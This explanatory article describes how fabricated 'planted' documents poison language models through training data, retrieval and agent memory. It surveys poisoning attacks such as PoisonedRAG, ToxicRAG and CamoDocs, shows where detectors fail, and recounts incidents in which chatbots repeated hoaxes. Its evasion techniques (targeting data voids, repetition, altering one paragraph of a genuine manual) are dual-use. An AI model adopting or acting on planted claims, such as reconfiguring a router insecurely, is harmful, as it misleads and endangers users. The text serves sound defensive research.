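# Planted documents: how language models come to repeat fabricated sources as authoritative

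## How a planted document reaches a language model

A planted document is a text that someone fabricates or alters so that a language model will treat its claims or recommendations as reliable. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A planted document can be a scientific paper, a product review or a page of software documentation. The people who act on its claims often see only the model's answer.

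Suppose someone publishes a support page for a cheap home router, designed to look like the manufacturer's own manual. Most of the page is correct, but one paragraph tells owners whose connection keeps dropping to turn on remote administration and keep the factory password, claiming that a new password makes the connection less stable. These settings let anyone on the internet who knows the factory password log in and take over the router. Weeks later, an owner with a bad connection asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot searches the web and finds only a handful of pages about the router, including the fake manual. It answers that the manufacturer recommends remote administration with the default password. The owner might have been wary of an unfamiliar website, but this advice comes in a tidy paragraph from an assistant that has been right about other things, so the owner changes the setting.

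Whoever wrote the page had no access to the chatbot, the company that runs it or the owner's computer, and did not need to know which chatbot the owner would ask.

### What a model has learned and what it has in front of it

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set them. Developers first collect a huge amount of text from across the internet and remove duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the network processes this text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network's predictions are wrong. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using smaller, more carefully chosen datasets and feedback on the model's answers.

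*How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the facts a model can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text. No one types in a list of facts during pre-training. These facts make up the model's prior knowledge, meaning what it holds in its weights before it reads any document. The weights contain no record of provenance, meaning where a statement came from and who wrote it, so a model cannot simply look up whether it learned something from an encyclopedia or from a stranger's comment.

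The other source of an answer is the context window, the text a model can read while answering. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the data the model was trained on. The window holds the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, retrieved pages and the results of any tools. Anthropic's current models have windows of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Reading a page in the context window does not change the model's weights.

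Since a model's prior knowledge stops at the date of its training data and is thin on obscure subjects, developers often have a system fetch documents first and then have the model answer from them. This design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on such systems, set it out in two steps. An encoder E converts the question q and every document in a collection D into lists of numbers, and a similarity function scores how close each document is to the question. The retriever R keeps the k documents with the highest scores. Then the model, F, produces the answer y:

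y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

where P is the developer's standing instructions. The author of the router page controls one item in D and none of the other terms. That is enough to change y, provided the page lands among the k that the retriever keeps and the model relies on it.

When a chatbot searches the web, D is the whole open web, and a search engine retrieves documents from it. An agent is a model that works through a task using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and the result of each step goes into its context window before the next. A coding agent, for instance, reads files and documentation, writes code and runs commands. The harness is the software around the model that gives it these tools and controls which of its commands may run.

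### The three routes

The slowest route is through the training data. Developers scrape this data from the public web, so anyone who can add text to a page their crawlers visit, even a page someone else owns, has some chance of getting that text into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated how planted comments pass through crawling, text extraction and filtering. They estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page from a large web crawl has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. The rate is small, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection.

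The person who plants the text cannot choose which copies survive and has to wait for a developer to train the next model. Once the claim is in the weights, it can stay for as long as the model is in service, and Graf and colleagues note that removing it may mean retraining from scratch. Everyone who uses the model is at risk, including customers of other companies that have built products on it, and switching off web search does not help. One fake router manual among billions of pages would probably leave little trace, so this route suits someone who can repeat a claim in many places.

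A planted document takes effect sooner when the model retrieves it. On the open web, anyone who can publish a page that a search engine ranks well can plant one, and this is easier than it may seem. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, ran searches for 225 products and sorted the results by who is allowed to write on each page. In 52% of the searches, the top result was user-generated, meaning it came from a forum, question-and-answer site, blog platform or other site where any account holder can post without an editor's approval. In 74%, at least one of the top three results was user-generated. Company chatbots that answer from an internal collection are also vulnerable. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives the examples of a product review and a support ticket, which outsiders can submit through normal channels and which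 may then enter the collection.

The effect lasts as long as the page stays in the search index and ranks high enough to be retrieved. If the host deletes the fake manual and the search engine drops it, the model will answer the next owner's question from the remaining pages. Until then, one document can reach every user whose question retrieves it, and a filter that checks only what users type will miss it.

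Many assistants now save notes for later conversations, and a false statement that gets into those notes can remain there after the page it came from is gone. Karunanidhi (2026) points out in *Utility Under Attack* that an agent that stores such a statement once will retrieve it in every future session where it matches the question. In a test on a standard memory benchmark, the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30% when plainly worded false statements made up 1.2% of the stored material.

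The third route is documentation that an agent reads and then acts on. An agent finds such a document much as a chatbot finds a web page. If the owner of the router had asked an agent with access to the home network to fix the connection, the agent would have read the fake manual, logged in and changed the setting without giving the owner a chance to question the advice. Coding agents routinely consult and act on manuals, the notes that programmers leave in a project, and pages on package registries (the servers from which software libraries are downloaded). Anyone who can publish a library, or get an edit accepted into shared documentation, can write to this material. For example, poisoned documents were made for Context Hub, a shared store of documentation for coding agents.

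The context window empties when the session ends, but if the agent has acted on a planted document, the library it installed or the configuration file it altered stays in place. The risk then spreads from the agent's user to whoever runs the resulting software. In its classification of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns more generally that an application may turn a model's output into a command and execute it without human supervision.

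### Hallucination, prompt injection and backdoors

Planted documents have three close neighbours, and people regularly mix them up.

If the chatbot had recommended remote administration when no page did, that would have been a hallucination, a claim invented by the model. The usual remedy for hallucination is to give the model documents to answer from, but a planted document can be among them. When chatbots described bixonimania, a disease that researchers had made up, as a real condition, they were repeating something that existed in writing. The two failures can also occur together. Luo and Chen replaced real brands with invented ones in retrieved pages and found that models which recommended the fake product often added invented details. Asked about screen protectors, two models said an invented brand had a reputation in technical forums, which the altered pages never mentioned.

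Prompt injection is text inside a document that gives the model instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model does so. This can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one run of text and only predicts what comes next. Nothing in the technology marks one part as instructions and the other as material to be judged. The planted router page addresses the router's owner in the ordinary voice of a manual, whereas an injected version would address the chatbot and tell it what to reply.

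Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, surveyed prompt injections on live websites and found about 70% of them in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments in the code. A planted document does not need to be hidden, because it works by looking normal to both people and models.

In a triggered backdoor, an attacker arranges for a model or retrieval system to behave properly until a particular word or phrase appears. A backdoored chatbot would give sound advice about routers to everybody except users whose questions contained the phrase. A planted claim needs no trigger, so any ordinary question on the subject may bring it out. Graf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 250 documents are enough to install a backdoor during training, regardless of the model's size. That finding applies to triggered backdoors and does not establish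 how many pages it would take to change what a model tells everyone about a well-known product.

### Why an order is easier to catch than a falsehood

Software can look for signs of a planted instruction, such as a command, an appeal to the model, or an attempt to override earlier instructions. A false statement may contain none of these. In Karunanidhi's memory test, one planted entry gives a user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 when the correct number is 20. The entry is grammatical, polite and relevant, and only the number is wrong. A filter would need the correct number to detect the error, and as Karunanidhi remarks, a system that already had that number wouldn't need the memory.

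Karunanidhi's screening system caught 83% of prompt injections but refused none of 360 false memories. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to flag malicious text before it reaches a chatbot. The model caught 99.4% of the attacks in a test set much like its training data, but it passed as safe 298 of 300 passages that contained fabricated facts and no instructions. Before training, the same model had flagged 14% of these passages, so learning to detect instructions seems to have made it worse at detecting fabricated facts.

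*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) tested a system designed to detect misinformation and poisoned documents, and it failed in the same way as the two systems built to find instructions. It reliably detected overt tampering, but facts changed in place, with the surrounding text left alone, were close to undetectable, and no adjustment of its thresholds recovered them. The system lacked knowledge of the world from outside the document. Rai says the first two systems failed because they were built for a different task, but this result suggests that isn't the full explanation.

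Fake pages are sometimes easy to detect. One about a famous phone contradicts thousands of genuine pages, so a system that compares sources has a fair chance of noticing. A fake page about a cheap router is harder to catch because the router is in a data void, a subject with so few genuine pages that there may be nothing to compare. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the same difficulty with skilfully written injections, which are as hard to detect as lies and often have to be detected without the necessary context.

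Orders and statements are also harder to tell apart than these tests suggest, especially in documentation, because manuals are full of commands. Rai's example is a sentence telling the reader to delete all previous output, which is harmless in the manual of a disk utility and suspicious in the middle of a news story. Rai put identical sentences into 120 pairs of such settings. The trained detector judged both halves of a pair correctly 75% of the time, against 17.5% for a keyword filter. Prompt-Guard-86M, a detector from Meta that looks at the text without the user's question, scored 9%, largely because it flagged ordinary instructions; in Rai's main test it flagged 69% of the harmless passages. Mild wording has the opposite effect and causes detectors to miss planted instructions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a later version of the same detector on instructions embedded in documents.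 The detector missed 22% of those with harmful wording and 69% of those that quietly redirected the model's behaviour.

In a manual, "Install this package" is both an instruction and a claim that the package exists, does the job and is safe. If someone has planted the page, that claim is false. A coding agent that ignored every such sentence could hardly set up any software, and the genuine manual may contain the same sentence with a different package name.

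## How a planted page gets retrieved

The fake router manual has no effect until a search retrieves it for someone's question, which requires it to rank above nearly everything else written about dropped connections.

### From the question to the answer

Take a company that runs a support chatbot on its own collection of documents. Before any customer arrives, the system cuts the documents into passages and encodes each one. The resulting list of numbers, called an embedding, places texts with similar meanings close together. When a customer asks why a router keeps losing its connection, the system scores every passage d against the question q:

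S(q, d) = sim(f_Q(q), f_D(d))

Here f_Q and f_D are the encoders for questions and documents, which may be the same network, and sim is usually the cosine similarity or dot product of the two embeddings. The model receives the k highest-scoring passages (commonly five) and answers from them. The score reflects how close a passage is in meaning to the question, but not whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

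Ranking works differently on the open web, where search engines consider a page's standing as well as how closely it matches the query. Standing depends, for instance, on how many other sites link to the page and how well established its host is. An unknown person's new website starts with very little standing.

Suppose the support chatbot's collection holds these seven passages. The scores are invented.

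| Rank | Passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum thread about dropped connections | 0.86 |
| 2 | Genuine manual, troubleshooting page | 0.84 |
| 3 | Planted manual page | 0.81 |
| 4 | Magazine guide to better wifi | 0.77 |
| 5 | Shop's question-and-answer page | 0.74 |
| 6 | Review of the router | 0.69 |
| 7 | Genuine manual, page on changing the factory password | 0.52 |

With a cut-off of five, the model reads the planted page alongside four genuine passages. The real manual's page telling owners to change the factory password would have exposed the planted one, but it is about security and hardly mentions connections, so it ranks last and the model never sees it. The planted page would also have ranked near the bottom if it had discussed remote administration without mentioning dropped connections.

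Even when the planted page makes the cut, the model may still go by what the other four passages say. So an attack needs two things to happen:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted once retrieved)

Router owners describe the same fault in many different ways, so a planted page may not be retrieved for all of their questions. If it reaches the top five results for 60% of them, and the model passes on its advice in 75% of those cases, the attack succeeds 45% of the time (0.60 × 0.75). An attacker can try to raise either rate, but the attack will rarely succeed if one of them is near zero.

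### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack on retrieval-augmented generation built around these two requirements, which it called the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI, and adds a few texts to the collection. The attacker cannot read the rest of the collection or send questions to the model. In the harder of two versions, the attacker also doesn't know which retriever the system uses.

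The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question matches it as closely as possible but gives the model no answer to adopt. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts. The first was meant to match the question, and in the harder version it was the question itself. The second was a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated the false answer as fact.

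The researchers tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three standard question sets, planting five texts per question. In the harder version, a system running Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, which uses a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. It did so for 99% of the questions from HotpotQA, which also uses Wikipedia, and 91% of those from MS-MARCO, which uses 8.8 million web passages. GPT-4 did no better than PaLM 2 on Natural Questions. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model reads only the passages closest to the question, and the planted texts were closer than almost any others.

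Zou and colleagues also ran simpler attacks that met only one of the conditions. On Natural Questions, planted texts that contained only the question took all five retrieved places but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. False passages without the part designed to get them retrieved took about half of the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, these passages took nearly every place and produced the false answer on every question.

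The 97% is weaker evidence that models easily adopt false claims than it appears, because almost everything the model read was planted. The system retrieved five texts, the attacker had planted five, and on Natural Questions 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. To answer correctly, the model would have had to contradict every passage it was given, using prior knowledge it may not have had, since the same system answered only 70% of these questions correctly without any attack.

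### One document, or ten in disguise

Later attacks tried to use fewer texts or make them harder to spot. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to a single text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept that limit and presented the planted document as news that the accepted answer has changed. The document acknowledges the old answer, reports made-up events that supposedly overturned it, and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In the paper's example, the document says that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise as Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. It then reports that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected a long-standing error, and that film archives now attribute the role to Hugh Grant. A genuine passage naming Greg Wise no longer contradicts the planted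 document, because the genuine passage could be out of date.

Lu and colleagues tested four open Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models gave the false answer to 86–91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74–80% from HotpotQA and 61–63% from MS-MARCO. In the same tests, PoisonedRAG produced the false answer 22–46% of the time when restricted to one document. Much of its original success evidently came from filling the context window with copies.

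On MS-MARCO, a planted PoisonedRAG document was among the five retrieved for 88% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to 37%. With ToxicRAG, retrieval fell to 66% but false answers rose to 62%. Dividing the false-answer rate by the retrieval rate suggests that the model adopted the planted answer in roughly four out of ten cases where a PoisonedRAG document was retrieved, and in more than nine out of ten with ToxicRAG. These ratios are approximate because Lu and colleagues counted a retrieval whenever any planted document came up, including one written for a different question.

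The higher figures come from very small collections. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues added 100 planted passages to only 115 to 127 genuine ones, so nearly half of the collection was fake. The HotpotQA collection held 200 genuine passages. MS-MARCO, with about 9,100, was the closest to a realistic search and had the lowest success rates. Each figure also comes from a single run. The success rate for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions was 88% in the main test but 71% in a comparison of retrievers, in a run with apparently the same settings.

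The earlier attacks copy the user's question into the planted text, which genuine documents rarely do. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from this weakness. A simple filter that discards any retrieved text containing a close match to the question cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and two other attacks to below 12%, with little effect on ordinary answers.

In their own attack, each planted document leaves out the question and joins accurate material on the subject to a false passage. Some defences look for tight clusters of similar texts, so an optimisation program replaces some words in the accurate part to spread the documents' embeddings apart. A small language model screens the replacements to keep the text readable.

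Jung and colleagues planted ten such documents per question and tested them against seven defences. On HotpotQA, the average success rate was 61.80% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 55.09% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are commercial products, but they are their makers' smaller and cheaper models. The planted documents made up less than 0.04% of each collection but at least half of what the systems typically retrieved. The most effective defence, TrustRAG, removes tight clusters of retrieved documents and those that conflict with the model's prior knowledge. With no attack under way, Jung and colleagues also tested it on questions about invented events, which a model can answer only from documents. TrustRAG discarded 91% of what the system had retrieved, and correct answers dropped from 29% to 6%.

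### Who can write to the collection

All of these attacks begin with the planted texts already in the collection. To study poisoning in isolation, Jung and colleagues assume that an attacker can add texts to the collection. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any real system would allow this.

The assumption that an attacker can add text is reasonable for collections built from public sources. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and they point out that anyone can set up a website for a crawler to find. The assumption is much harder to justify for a hospital's treatment guidelines or a law firm's contracts, where an outsider cannot normally add a file. The attacker would need to be an employee, steal an employee's account, or find a channel through which the collection takes in outside text, such as customer reviews or support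 tickets. Only some companies have such channels, so a success rate measured after the text is in place is weak evidence of how often someone could attack a private collection in practice.

The tests also favor the attacker by asking the exact question each document targets. The attacker who planted the router page cannot know whether an owner will write "keeps dropping", "no internet after ten minutes" or just the error code from the router's screen. Unexpected wording lowers the chance of retrieval, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

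These studies measure fairly well how often models adopt planted text, at least for smaller models answering short factual questions. Such a model often repeats a suitable text once it is in the context window. On the open web, the attacker's difficulty is getting a page to rank, since publishing one is trivial.

### Getting to the top of a web search

The easiest way for a planted page to rank highly is to target a data void, a term that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes to Microsoft researchers. Lawfare expects trouble where credible coverage is thin, fact-checks are few or reporting is scattered across languages. One of its main examples is the Russian propaganda operation Storm-1516, which spread stories that Ukrainian officials were spending Western aid on villas and yachts. The stories reached JD Vance, then a senator, and Representative Marjorie Taylor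 Greene.

A void can be as narrow as a single question. Thousands of pages discuss any popular phone, but there may be none on whether it interferes with a particular model of hearing aid. Whoever writes that page has a good chance of ranking first when someone asks. An attacker can easily create a void this narrow by inventing a term, a contest or a medical condition that no one else has written about.

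Where genuine pages compete with the planted one, an attacker can pay for a better position. Many news sites and blogs sell sponsored articles, and press-release services distribute text to many outlets for a fee. The article's ranking then benefits from the site that carries it. The page may label the article as an advertisement, but a system that extracts only the article's body can drop the label.

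People can also take advantage of a site's reputation without paying. A post on a large forum benefits from the forum's reputation with search engines even if its author opened an account that morning. Luo and Chen found that more than half of product searches had a user-written page in first place, which suggests that planted posts have many opportunities to rank highly. Google's spam policy forbids some uses of this tactic, but a forum can hardly stop its members from recommending products.

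### The hot-dog contest

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology columnist at the BBC, tested how little effort it takes to exploit a data void. Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for a personal website. It ranked Germain first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist.

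Within a day, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked which technology journalists were the best hot-dog eaters. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

A claim that shows up in a model's answers within a day has almost certainly come through search, because developers do not retrain their models overnight. The title of Schneier on Security's blog post about Germain's test, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), wrongly suggests that the claim came through training. Nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so Germain's article had close to the maximum chance of being retrieved, and no other page contradicted it once a model had read it.

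Claude's better result is hard to interpret. Its search may not have returned the article, or the model may have discounted it, and one question on one subject is not enough to tell which. If the article only ranked lower in Claude's search, the same model could repeat the next planted article that ranks higher.

Google replied that such queries are rare. Queries about hot-dog-eating journalists surely are, but rare queries are where the risk lies. An attacker would struggle to get a fake page to the top for "best phone" but can target rarer queries instead. Questions about a little-known clinic, a small company's investment product or the settings of a cheap router are each rare, but the people who ask them may be about to spend money or act on medical advice. They are also the people least able to check the answer, because little else has been written on the subject.

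On 25 February, an anonymous commenter under the Schneier post reported that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, still named Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion when asked about the contest, but explained that the article was a deliberate fake. This is a single unverified report, though it fits the mechanism. By then people had filled the void with pages about the hoax, which a search could find along with the original. A planted page about an obscure router is unlikely to attract that kind of attention.

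### The rabies story

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that Vice President JD Vance had died of it too, although both men were alive. The claims came from Search Assist, a feature that writes a short summary above the search results.

The story began on Reddit, in r/poisonai, a group whose members post absurd falsehoods hoping that AI systems will pick them up. The group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The members' favourite falsehood was that Vance had died of rabies. They wrote dozens of posts mourning him, replied to one another as though he had died, and complained that chatbots were wrongly dismissing the news as satire.

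According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Search Assist's answer linked to an article on a site called WKNA49 and to an unrelated ABC News report. It did not cite Reddit, although most accounts of the case focus on Reddit. Dellinger (2026), for example, notes in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that AI systems cite Reddit very often and finds it unsurprising that a dedicated campaign there should work. WKNA49 looks like the website of a local television station in West Virginia, but Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes it as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI, and traces its article to the Reddit group. It is not clear whether someone placed the story there on purpose or the site's software collected it automatically, but either way the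 joke reached Search Assist as what looked like a local news report.

Dellinger attributes the answer partly to the campaign and partly to the AI inventing connections between its sources. The campaign seems to have contributed more. The strangest details were already in the WKNA49 article, including a deliberate bite from Vance and advice from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., that rabies could give a person superpowers. Search Assist repeated them and added a link to an ABC News story about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. The story never mentioned Trump, but the link to a well-known broadcaster made the answer look better supported than it was.

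The wording of the question created a data void, even though few subjects get more coverage than the health of an American president. A screenshot of the answer shows that the user searched for "when did trump die of rabies". Real news organisations do not publish articles saying that the president has not died of rabies, so the pages that best match those words are the hoax and genuine reports of other people's rabies deaths. Search Assist cited one of each. Someone who had asked how the president was doing would have got different pages.

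According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist generates its answers from the web pages it cites, and it links to only one or two of them. This makes the problem worse, because when one of two sources is planted, genuine pages can't outnumber it. Other companies make the models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools. Dellinger's list of these models includes GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two commercial models that Jung and colleagues tested, but the model that wrote the rabies answer is not publicly known.

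DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the result and promised updates.

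## What makes a model trust a source

Once a search retrieves a planted page, the attack succeeds only if the model adopts the page's claims. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist linked to only two sources for its rabies answer, and neither contradicted the other. More often, a model reads several pages that disagree, or a page that contradicts its prior knowledge, and repeats only one of the competing claims. Researchers have measured several features of a source that affect which claim the model repeats, and someone who fabricates a page can fake most of them.

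In this section, "trust" means only that some feature of a source makes a model more likely to repeat the source's claims.

### The name at the top

If a model repeats the BBC's claim over an unknown blog's, it may be responding to the BBC's name, or it may have learned the answer in training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this ambiguity by inventing both the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities from an existing dataset and altered one detail at a time, producing 7,440 pairs of small tables that each differ in a single value. One table might give a woman's eye colour as blue and the other as hazel. The model reads both tables and a question about her eye colour, then picks answer A or B. The two values are equally plausible, and the model cannot have learned the right one in training.

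The researchers then put the name of a source above each table. The sources were government agencies (the civil registry of an imaginary town, for instance), local newspapers, private individuals with common American names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Many models tend to pick the table in a particular position, whatever it contains. Schuster and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders and measured how far the answer moved when they added the sources. Let C be the two tables without sources, and C′ the same tables with source x above table A and source y above table B. The model gives each answer a raw probability p. Dividing by the total for the two answers gives A's share:

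P(A|C) = p(A|C) / (p(A|C) + p(B|C))

The source preference is the change in that share:

SP = P(A|C′) − P(A|C)

In this example with invented numbers, table A (blue eyes) comes from the civil registry and table B (hazel) from the social media account. Without sources, the model gives A a probability of 0.24 and B a probability of 0.56, with the rest going to other words, so A's share is 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30. With the sources added, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.44, and A's share rises to 0.45. The source preference is the difference, 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. The model would still answer "hazel", which remains more probable, but the measure captures how far the source names shift the probabilities. Averaging over thousands of pairs gives one score for each model and each pairing of source types.

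Every model gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the models' combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both private individuals and social media accounts. Schuster and colleagues attribute the ranking to human attitudes that the models learned from their training data.

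The effect of naming a government source depends heavily on what it is compared with. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, it moved the answer by 29.6 points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other table came from a social media account. For this model at least, whether a table had a named source seems to have mattered much more than whether that source was official.

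Forcing a choice between A and B might create preferences that would disappear if the model could decline to answer. The researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the sensible choice when two equally plausible claims come from unfamiliar sources. Most models rarely chose it. OLMo 2 7B gave it an average probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59.4% without sources and 45.8% with them. The same ranking of sources appeared in 11 of the 13 models.

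In all of these tests, only a line of text above a table identified the source, and the models could not check that the registry had issued the table. A chatbot that reads a manufacturer's name at the top of a fake manual is in much the same position. A web address is harder to fake than a letterhead, but a model receives it only if the search tool passes it on. The experiment did not test whether models give web addresses more weight.

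### Asking a model whom it trusts

A company choosing a model for its support chatbot might ask the model which sources it finds credible. Schuster and colleagues asked models questions of this kind, such as whether the Melvidra News Press or Matthew Chen was more credible, and compared the replies with what the models did when the same types of source disagreed. They made 195 comparisons, one for each of 15 contrasts in each of 13 models.

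In 139 of them, the model stated the preference it had acted on, but more strongly, and in 38 it stated the opposite. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models also agreed with one another more in their stated views (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement) than in their behaviour (0.59).

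Models' stated views on credibility seem closer to conventional opinion, which a model can recite without applying. A company that wants to know how its chatbot will treat a forum post that contradicts a manual has to test it with both documents.

### Popularity

Schuster and colleagues also compared sources of the same type but different reach, by adding circulation figures to newspapers and follower counts to social media accounts. All 13 models shifted towards the more popular source. Personal details had much weaker effects. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, older people, women, and newspapers from the same place as the subject of the question. The preference for women contrasts with earlier research, in which human readers tended to find men more credible.

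A source can easily fake popularity by buying followers or inventing a circulation figure. But the popularity of a claim may affect models differently from the popularity of its source. In a medical study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, discussed below, models accepted false health claims in nearly a third of neutral prompts. The rate fell to about an eighth when the prompt argued that the claim must be right because so many people believe it, while appeals to authority raised acceptance. The researchers also had the models judge whether the reasoning in each prompt was flawed, which may have made them more likely to reject an obvious appeal to popularity. A circulation figure under a newspaper's name makes no argument, so there is no fallacy to detect.

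### Saying it twice

The ranking of sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set the strongest type of source, a government agency, against the weakest, a social media account. They then gave the weaker side extra support in three ways and recorded how many points the preference moved.

| What the model reads against one government table | Average change in preference | Side the models favour |
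|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.90 | Social media |
| One table with both accounts named above it | 6.17 | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.04 | Social media |

Repeated text caused the first result, and the number of people behind the text had little effect. When the same two accounts were named above a single table, the models still favored the government. When one account's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to it, although a person who repeats a claim provides no new evidence. A repeated table with no source at all also beat a single table with a named source.

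Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. In a model, the effect lets an attacker overcome a poor reputation with little effort. If someone with no standing posts the fake router advice on two forums and a search retrieves both posts, the posts may outweigh the manufacturer's own page. Even one document may be enough, since a long fake manual that repeats its advice in several chapters could supply more than one of the retrieved passages. Repetition may also partly explain why PoisonedRAG did much better with five planted texts than with one.

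Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility and ignore simple repetition. These instructions helped, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model reduced the effect by up to 79.2%.

The repeated tables were exact copies, which software could easily remove before a model reads them. Copies on the open web are rarely exact, because people paraphrase, and the experiment did not test whether a paraphrase has the same effect. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, also had to answer without reasoning first. A current model that reasons before it answers might notice that two forum posts have the same author. The results show a tendency in this kind of model, but the size of the effect could be quite different in today's commercial chatbots.

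### Looking professional

Schuster and colleagues used tables to keep writing style from affecting their results. Style was a central concern for Omar and colleagues, whose study appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They tested 20 models, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), but the Mount Sinai hospital group's own announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives the number as nine.

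Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also selected 140 health myths from online forums and prepared 300 short clinical scenarios containing false claims. In the neutral version of the test, they asked the model to identify any medically incorrect or fabricated information.

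The models accepted about 46% of the false recommendations in the discharge notes and about 9% of the myths from forums, according to Particle News, an automated news digest. The models had been told to look for errors. A nurse who asks for a summary of a discharge note gives no such instruction, so the rate in ordinary use could well be higher.

Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, concludes in Mount Sinai's announcement that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The results support this less clearly than they seem to, because the discharge notes and the forum posts differed in their claims as well as their wording. The forum posts were common myths, such as the idea that rectal garlic strengthens the immune system, and models have probably been trained on many pages debunking them. The advice about cold milk was new and sounds harmless. The models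 also accepted few of the false claims in the 300 scenarios, which physicians had written, so professional wording can't be the whole explanation.

Unlike the scenarios, the discharge notes were genuine records of patients' treatment, each with one false line among many true ones. The true lines may have made the false one hard to spot. *Trustworthy RAG* similarly found that facts changed in place were close to undetectable. The fake router manual works the same way, since most of the page is correct. An attacker who copies a genuine document and alters one paragraph gets a professional format and accurate surrounding text with very little writing.

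Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. But size did not reliably predict how an individual model would do, and the model with the lowest practical rate of acceptance was mid-sized.

### What the model already knows

A model's prior knowledge should be enough for it to reject a planted page that claims Paris is the capital of Italy. A common test of whether a model knows a fact is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answer stays the same. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that consistent answers are a weak predictor of whether the model will keep its answer after reading a misleading text.

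Researchers collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, had answered correctly in 30 out of 30 attempts. After they added misleading context, the model answered only 33.8% of them correctly. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it read a discussion in which other AI agents agreed on Jacob Palis.

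Xu and colleagues argue that a fact is more secure when the model also knows the facts around it. A model that knows the rest of Viana's career is less likely to confuse Viana with another mathematician. To measure this, they wrote an average of about eight related questions for each of 2,000 facts. The score for a fact, which they call neighbour-consistency belief, is

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

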